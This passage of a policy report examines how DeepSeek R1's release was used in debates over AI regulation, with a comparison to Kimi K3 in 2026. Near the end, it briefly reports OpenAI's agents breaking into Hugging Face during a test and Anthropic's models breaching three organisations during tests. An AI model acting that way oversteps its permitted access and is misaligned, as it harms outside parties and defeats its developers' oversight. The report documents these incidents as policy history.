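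Trump revoked the AI order as promised on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, but the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the AI order together with dozens of others, and it opens with complaints about diversity policies and the border.

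Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave officials 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim. Neither China nor DeepSeek appears in the text, which Trump signed four days before investors reacted to R1 and Nvidia's share price crashed.

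On 27 January, the day of the crash, Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami. The official transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), is the best public evidence of how he connected the two subjects. He said he had been reading about the Chinese companies "today, and over the last couple of days", which would be after he signed both orders. His advisers may have known earlier, but nothing in the speech suggests that R1 prompted either order.

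Trump gave a different reason for revoking Biden's rules, which was to let AI companies concentrate on being the best instead of the most "woken". He said nobody knew whether DeepSeek's cheaper method was real, but if it was, he considered it "a positive" because American companies could use it too and spend less. He then called R1's release "a wake-up call for our industries", but didn't argue that it made lighter rules necessary. Earlier in the speech he had boasted of the largest deregulation campaign in history, with examples from power plants to electric cars, so he did not need R1 as a reason to deregulate AI as well.

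Meyer (2025), who thought DeepSeek had taken the administration by surprise, reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had posted that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's order. Sacks argued that the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Within a week of the revocation, an opponent of AI rules was citing R1 as a reason to do without them, as people worried about racing would have predicted. But Trump had already rescinded the order, so Sacks's argument cannot have caused that decision.

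The argument isn't strong on its merits either. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while Biden's order was in force. Developers had to report their tests but did not need government permission to launch, and writing a report costs very little compared with training a frontier model. R1 showed that DeepSeek had good engineers and cheap methods, but that doesn't mean American companies would have been further ahead without the reporting requirement.

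The revocation weakened a modest safeguard. The government lost its main legal basis for demanding test results, and afterwards depended largely on what companies chose to share. R1 did not cause that loss. It might have affected the review that followed, since officials were examining Biden's measures while DeepSeek was getting wide attention, but this is conjecture.

### What Vance told the Paris summit

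The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February was the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 with an "AI Safety Summit". France had chosen the new name in 2024, so it was already moving the emphasis away from safety before DeepSeek released R1.

Vice President JD Vance went much further in the same direction. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he conceded that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", though he didn't say which ones his government would keep.

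Vance made two arguments against regulation:

- Excessive rules could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off", because they would deter people from taking the necessary risks.
- Rules favour companies that are already large. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should check whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

The second argument deserves more attention than the first. A large company can afford lawyers and testing staff that a start-up cannot, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for some regulation. But the argument concerns how to design a rule, not whether the danger is real, and legislators can address it by exempting small developers.

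Adamson and Madhani (2025), covering the speech for the Associated Press, called it a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. That describes the tone fairly, but the two European laws Vance attacked by name were the Digital Services Act, which deals with online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. Neither addresses dangerous AI capabilities, and Vance objected to them over free speech and the cost to small companies.

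Vance did not name DeepSeek or China. He said "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He warned other countries against the regimes' subsidised "cheap tech", giving security cameras and 5G equipment as examples, and said that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". An AFP report carried by SpaceWar mentioned DeepSeek's success alongside these remarks. Vance came closest to mentioning the company when he said that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". He may have been hinting at DeepSeek's free app, but the saying comes from Silicon Valley and applies to many American products.

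Vance did not use R1 as an argument in the best-known speech of the period against AI safety rules. The omission may have been tactical. He was telling the audience that the United States led the world in AI and intended to stay there, and a reminder that a Chinese company had just matched OpenAI on several tests would have weakened that message. He may also not have needed R1, since he could have given almost the same speech in December, before R1 was released.

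### The declaration and Europe's response

About 60 countries signed a French-led declaration calling for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and the White House offered no immediate explanation, according to NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*. Vance's speech suggests a likely reason, but this is an inference.

Britain did not sign either. A government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain thought the declaration was too weak. Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which the government denied. China signed, so the refusals did not split the summit between Western countries and China. The declaration was not binding, so refusing to sign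 it removed no safeguard.

R1 was potentially good news for European leaders. If a company without Silicon Valley's budget could almost catch up, perhaps a European one could too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a similar case in Paris, saying that the AI race was far from over and global leadership was "still up for grabs". She used this argument to ask for investment, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion. President Macron advertised French nuclear electricity to companies building data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" (Associated Press, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025).

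Macron also wanted simpler rules, and said that Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. This was closer to deregulation. R1 gave politicians a new example to support the demand, but it was already familiar. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had told the Commission in a report on competitiveness that complicated rules were holding back European technology companies.

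Meanwhile, the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, went ahead on schedule. Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February, less than two weeks after R1's release.

### The withdrawn liability law

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. To win damages, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's software, for example, normally has to show that someone was at fault and that the fault led to the rejection. This is difficult if only the company can see how the software works. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output unless the company proved otherwise.

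On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal. The official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the European Parliament. Vance's speech can't have been the cause, because the Commission takes more than a day to prepare its annual programme. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied that American pressure in general had played a part and said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive.

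The official reason is credible. The proposal had made little progress in more than two years, partly because legislators had set it aside while negotiating the AI Act. In October 2024 the EU had also adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of damage without proving fault. Critics could therefore argue that much of the AI proposal was redundant.

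However, the Parliament had not abandoned it. Axel Voss, its lead negotiator, was still working on the text and objected strongly to the withdrawal. The Commission made a political choice to give up at that moment, and it was clearly concerned about competition with the United States and China. R1 may have added to that concern. But there is no visible link between the model and this decision, and one is very unlikely because the Commission would have had to change its plans within three weeks of R1's release.

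The withdrawal deprived Europeans of a possible future protection. Companies have a financial reason to prevent harm they expect to pay for, and the directive would have strengthened that reason. But it had never been in force, so withdrawing it did not weaken existing protections.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not otherwise change, and he gave it a new team on criminal misuse.

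The British government had turned towards growth before R1. On 13 January it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, with many measures to attract data centres and speed up the use of AI. The plan also supported the institute, but under its old name, so it does not show that ministers had already decided on the change.

A wish to get on with the new American administration seems to explain the change better than R1 does, and the reason Kyle gave does not depend on R1. The institute worked closely with its US counterpart and with American developers, and Trump and Vance had both complained about ideological bias in AI. Dropping work on bias and speech would have removed an obvious source of friction.

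The change also weakened safety work less than the name suggests. The institute's remit stayed the same or grew for the risks this report mostly covers, such as AI help with weapons. It tested OpenAI's o3 before the model's launch two months later. But the change was a loss for people who care mainly about discrimination by AI systems, and they had good reason to object.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

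R1's influence is clear from the measures governments took against DeepSeek. Italy's privacy regulator first questioned the company, then on 30 January ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices, saying they posed an unacceptable security risk, though private citizens could still use them. In mid-February South Korea suspended new downloads of the app until DeepSeek improved its handling of personal data.

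In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology from China at the end of January. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the much narrower No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, modeled on an earlier law against TikTok.

Without R1, governments would have taken hardly any of these steps in those weeks, because few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before its release. But they already had precedents for such restrictions when the Chinese app became popular enough to turn up on officials' phones. Australia, for example, had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018 and banned TikTok from government devices in 2023.

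The restrictions concerned where data went and who could access it. DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. A ban on the app protects civil servants' documents from that access, but it does not address R1's weak refusals or the complete lack of blocks that Amodei said Anthropic found when testing it on biological weapons. It also does not affect copies of the weights, which anyone could run on their own computer or rent from Microsoft without sending data to China.

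### How R1 served both arguments

Sacks and the two congressmen drew opposite conclusions about rules from the same event, but a politician could agree with all three. The case for looser rules at home depends on R1's quality and price. If a Chinese company is close behind, any burden on American developers can appear to help it. The case for restrictions depends on who owns DeepSeek, and would apply even to a mediocre app if enough officials used it. In Miami, Trump took a similar view of TikTok. He admitted to "a little bias" in favour of the app, which he thought had helped him with young voters, but he did not want China involved in it.

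The combination also benefits American AI companies, which get fewer obligations while the government keeps a much cheaper competitor out of its own offices. This may partly explain why measures against DeepSeek met so little resistance. Governments were willing to give up a cheap and capable product for security when the company losing business was foreign, so they did not treat R1 as proof that security must give way to speed.

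A country can apply its rules to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. Sacks's objection that China would not impose the same rules on itself overlooks this. When DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, the regulator disagreed and used the GDPR against the company. Twelve days later in Paris, Vance criticised the same law as a burden on small firms. A general safety rule would work similarly. If DeepSeek also had to meet it, American developers would not fall behind DeepSeek among American customers.

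They could still fall behind in other countries or in military uses, and regulators cannot easily enforce such a rule against people who have downloaded the weights. The objection has some force in those cases, but it is much weaker for commercial services like the app that Italy blocked, because a government can block them within its own country.

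## The use of R1 in the campaign against US state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most of the new AI rules that American developers might face came from the states. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt some state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, citing R1 as evidence that China was catching up. The argument reappeared at a Senate hearing that May and in a presidential order that December, but by then politicians were talking about China or unnamed adversaries rather than DeepSeek. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, and California, New York and Illinois had adopted safety rules for the most advanced models.

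### OpenAI's request

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 called for an AI Action Plan, and the government invited public comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, published 10,068 of them.

OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on 13 March with a letter from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane wrote that R1 reasoned no better than several American models, but that its release mattered because it showed how close the competition with China had become. He concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, but gave no evidence for either claim.

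Lehane then listed state AI laws among China's advantages. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would burden only the American companies. OpenAI wanted companies that cooperated with the federal government to receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Its only example of such rules was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

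In exchange, companies would keep federal officials informed about risks and let them test the companies' models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would also share classified intelligence about threats and make its contracts easier to win. Lehane suggested that the US AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The offer was modest, because most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for such testing under Biden (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had given the US and UK AI safety institutes a version of o1 before its launch. OpenAI was now proposing to continue a voluntary practice, which it could still stop, in return for permanent relief from laws that would bind it.

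R1 supports only the claim that China was close behind. It is not evidence that state laws were slowing American developers, because no state had a frontier safety law in force when DeepSeek released the model.

OpenAI had also wanted this relief before R1. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules rather than a patchwork of states. Lehane wrote in his letter that the proposals, apart from an updated one on copyright, come from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, which the company first published on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* concluded that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for "before anyone had heard of" the company. On state laws, OpenAI's record supports that conclusion, since R1 gave it a new and famous example for a request it had already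 made.

The letter also cites "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) repeated the number and noted that federal preemption could eliminate the bills instantly. But few bills become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills for all of 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, were enacted. At that rate, the 781 bills would have produced around 90 laws. Many of these would have covered subjects such as deepfakes, which have little to do with the frontier rules OpenAI wanted Congress to override.

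### What other companies used DeepSeek to argue

Google, Anthropic and Meta sent proposals too. Just Security compared responses from companies, think tanks and other groups, and found preemption to be a common theme, but the four AI developers used DeepSeek in very different ways:

| Company | Does it name DeepSeek? | What it uses DeepSeek to support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Relief from state AI laws, and the right to train on copyrighted work |
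| Anthropic | Yes | More government testing of AI models |
| Meta | Yes | No export controls on open models |
| Google | No | Nothing, although it also asks for preemption |

Anthropic (2025) cited R1's weak safeguards on biological weapons, which Amodei had already criticised, to argue that the government should be able to test future models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It added that the law should require developers to test for critical risks if evidence of them emerged, but it did not ask for preemption.

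Meta was concerned that Washington might restrict the release of its open models. In the passage Platformer quotes, Meta warned that export controls would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" to set the world's AI standard.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and complained of a "chaotic patchwork". It cited "global AI competition" as the reason but did not mention R1. Google was less exposed to DeepSeek than OpenAI was, yet wanted much the same relief, which suggests that the industry would have made this request without R1.

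### The Senate hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), opens with a speech by the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. He said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation". Cruz did not name DeepSeek in his speech, nor did Altman in his written statement. Smith later said that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, but his concerns were data and propaganda.

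Cruz took the early internet as his model. He said Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not stifle online trade. The moratorium initially ran for three years, not ten, and Congress extended it several times. It covered only certain taxes, and websites still had to obey state laws on fraud and consumer protection, so it is a weak precedent for suspending safety rules.

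Altman had told another Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that the new hearing marked a notable shift in stance for Altman and some other industry leaders. Altman now said it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules, which PBS reported as a warning against a patchwork of state laws.

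Afterwards Cruz said that all four witnesses had agreed it would be "disastrous" to adopt heavy-handed, EU-style regulation at the state or national level (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). His question had already called the rules heavy-handed, which made agreement likely, and the answers don't show what the witnesses thought of a law requiring, for example, a published safety plan. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed the government's standards institute to help develop standards, three of them said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025)).

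### The failed moratorium and the Action Plan

Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium went far beyond what OpenAI had asked for in March, because it also covered rules on deepfakes and discrimination. Cruz rewrote the provision in the Senate to tie it to federal broadband money. Amodei, who agreed with Cruz about the importance of beating China, opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* as too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

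The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was less widespread than the vote suggests, because Cruz's compromise with other Republicans had just collapsed and he voted to remove a measure he had championed. Still, after two months of making its case about China, his side could not keep Republicans united.

The administration published its Action Plan three weeks later under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan advised federal agencies not to direct AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass prudent ones. It did not override any state law. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan, including its support for safety testing, and again asked for export controls and transparency standards. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also praised the plan in a paid interview that Axios published as *Inside the AI race*. He said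 the United States now had the framework to win but still faced "challenges at the state level".

### The December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to federal broadband money left over once the networks were paid for. The order cited a race with unnamed adversaries as the reason for these steps. It singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which deals with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

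Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its March proposals that preemption would take an act of Congress. The order could still pressure states by threatening them with lawsuits and lost funding.

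xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This is the clearest case in the campaign of a state weakening a safeguard, but R1 had no visible part in it. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and China's progress has little bearing on whether a bank should check its lending software for bias.

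### What a frontier law costs a developer

California passed a new frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic supported the new law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report on each new model by launch, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act, which gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026.

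Duties like these would probably cost too little to make the US lose a race with China. Most of the companies concerned already published frameworks and system cards. If one of them hired 20 more people at $500,000 each to handle the extra paperwork, it would spend $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company that only just reached California's threshold, and far less for OpenAI or Google. There seems to be no independent estimate of the cost, but it would have to be many times higher than this to affect who builds the best model.

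Delay is a more serious concern. If a law had required OpenAI and Google to publish their reports on deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch instead of afterwards, each launch might have been delayed by about three weeks. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, so a three-week delay would have cut that lead by about a sixth.

That is the most support R1 gives OpenAI's argument, and it is probably an overestimate. A company that knows the rule can write the report while it is still testing. A late launch keeps customers waiting but doesn't stop the company from training its next model. SB 1047 might have caused longer delays, because it would have required safeguards before training began and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI had a better case against that bill than against the laws the states enacted.

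R1 itself would have fallen outside California's law. DeepSeek reported about 2.9 million chip-hours for the final training runs of V3, R1-Zero and R1. An H800 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the low-precision format that DeepSeek used. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, they would have performed 2.9 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 operations, or roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the law's threshold.

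OpenAI could use this to support its complaint, because a Chinese company had matched o1 with a model too small for the law to cover. But the law would also have exempted an American start-up that copied DeepSeek's methods. The figure shows that the threshold can miss a capable model, which is a better argument for changing the threshold than for scrapping the law's duties.

### The case for one national standard

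The best case for federal preemption of state AI laws does not depend on R1 or China. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a pandemic or cyberattack it helped cause would cross state borders. The federal government, unlike any state, has the classified knowledge needed to judge such dangers. If the largest state writes its own rule, companies will probably follow it nationwide, and people in other states will live under a law their representatives never voted on.

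Some state rules may also conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He says such inconsistencies cost small businesses the most and might drive some services out of a state. This is a real problem for companies that use AI, but California's and New York's frontier laws place few requirements on small businesses.

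CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. So 94% of the estimated benefit depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show how much a safety report would cost.

The moratorium would have removed the states' rules without setting a national standard to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November 2026, with support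 from both parties (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

The effect of a federal rule depends on whether it is a ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York would lose its 72-hour limit under a ceiling but could keep it under a floor. Requirements could still vary by state under a floor, but companies could usually meet them all by following the strictest, in this case by reporting within 72 hours. A floor seems better for frontier safety, at least until Congress has shown that it will update its own rules as models improve.

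### Where preemption stood in December 2026

The Trump administration took further steps against state AI laws after the December order, none of them a statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC disputes that the commission has this power.

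The leading bill in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 4 June draft proposed to preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group quickly objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

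Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Like California's law, it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their powers to regulate companies that only use AI and to protect children. The bill is much narrower than the moratorium, but it covers most of what the state frontier laws cover.

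In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, eighteen months after proposing a voluntary scheme. The change was more likely a response to its own agents breaking into Hugging Face that July than to anything DeepSeek had done.

The November 2026 elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's preemption clause set a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

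## A second Chinese release in July 2026 as a comparison

By 2026 American opponents of AI rules had largely stopped mentioning DeepSeek, but that summer another Chinese company gave them a new example. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored close to the best American ones, and share prices fell again. The circumstances were partly the same as with R1, so if a closer Chinese rival makes US developers less careful, K3 should have had some of the same effect.

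Safety practices appear to have become stricter after K3's release on 16 July. Within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and in September OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. But on the day K3 came out, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, which OpenAI soon traced to its own agents. The changes could be a response to either K3 or the break-in.

### How close K3 came, and at what price

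K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranks K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56). Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), also places K3 behind the two leaders overall.

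K3's test scores may overstate its ability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models and more likely six, partly because Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, compared its coding to that of the best public models of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. thezvi also notes that preliminary figures put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, and lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off a similar panic, nearly all of them Chinese releases. An American executive who expected steady Chinese progress would have learned much less from K3 than from R1.

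K3 was not especially cheap either. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 writes a lot of text to reach an answer, so customers saved less per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per test task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. By comparison, o1-preview's token price had been about 27 times R1's.

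### Two similar crashes with different losers

Taboga compares how markets reacted to the two releases. For R1 he uses the period from 24 to 27 January 2025, and for K3 the period from 15 to 17 July 2026, because investors responded to K3 at once. These are some of the price changes he reports:

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
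| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. In Taboga's reading, R1 lowered the expected demand for chips because DeepSeek claimed that training it had been very cheap. Moonshot made no such claim for K3. He thinks investors learned from K3 that one more credible company could sell a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which mainly hurt other companies selling such models. Zhipu fits this explanation well, because its GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until then, with a score of 51, and unlike Alibaba, it had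 no large business in phones, shopping or cloud services to fall back on.

As with R1, Taboga does not treat the K3 returns as an estimate of the release's effect. The K3 window also included company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Some of this news may have added to the losses and some may have offset them, so he does not treat the figures as even an upper limit on K3's effect.

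The comparison has further weaknesses. Taboga measures changes between closing prices, so his figures cover one trading session for R1 and two for K3. He also has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, because neither company was listed then. The table therefore cannot show that shares in such companies avoided a fall after R1.

Some of Zhipu's loss may have come before the launch. *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, dates the release to 17 July, Asian time, and puts Zhipu's fall at 28%. If the 28% fall was for 17 July alone and Taboga's two-day figure is also right, the shares had already dropped about 10% on 16 July.

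The returns suggest that investors saw K3 as a modest threat to American developers. Alphabet and Meta, which train their own models, both did worse than in January 2025, when Meta's shares rose. The futures on OpenAI and Anthropic also fell, but people trade them on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few orders can move the price. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, lost almost nothing.

### Did American companies have models in reserve?

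Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). It cost the same as Opus 4.8 and immediately topped Artificial Analysis' ranking (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash days earlier.

Taboga probably names the wrong model in his account of these launches. He writes that K3 scored higher at release than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic then improved on with Opus 5. Elsewhere in the study he compares K3 with Opus 4.8, as does Artificial Analysis, his source for the scores. Opus 4.5 was an older model that K3 could have beaten without being near the frontier. K3 also scored higher than Opus 4.8, but only by one point.

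He also mentions speculation that US companies keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up, but adds that no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic had certainly begun Opus 5 before K3 came out, so K3 could at most have changed the launch date. Nobody could train and test such a model in eight days, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, as May 2026.

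The timing alone is poor evidence even of that. American companies launched four leading models in the 37 days before K3: Fable 5, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. At that rate, any eight days would include about 0.9 launches on average (8 × 4/37). If launches came at random, the chance of at least one would be about 58%. A company that releases a major model every couple of months will also usually have one nearly ready, without deliberately holding it back.

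Google's record is evidence against the idea that AI labs in general were holding back stronger models. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late because it had missed performance targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Decoder. Google is unlikely to have put up with the criticism if it had a better model ready to release.

A reserve of tested models matters for safety because a company can bring forward the launch of a model it has already tested without skipping anything. If it is still testing, it has to hurry or wait. Outsiders can't tell from launch dates which situation Anthropic was in that July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) credits the new model with better safety, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic cut tests to answer K3.

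### The pauses and the withheld model

The main events of the following months were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and Moonshot releases K3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during tests |
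| 7 August | OpenAI says that its unreleased model Astra may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and pauses some internal work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical and limits access to its full cyber capabilities |
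| 25 September | OpenAI has by now announced a broader pause for its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare a model for release. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning, a reward-based training method, for R1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic similarly stopped outside cyber evaluations and the training exercises it considered riskiest, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

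These safeguards put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. Pausing a training run for two weeks gives rivals that long to catch up, and OpenAI could not assume that Moonshot would wait. Limiting Astra's cyber capabilities to a small group of testers also meant turning away customers who would have paid for them.

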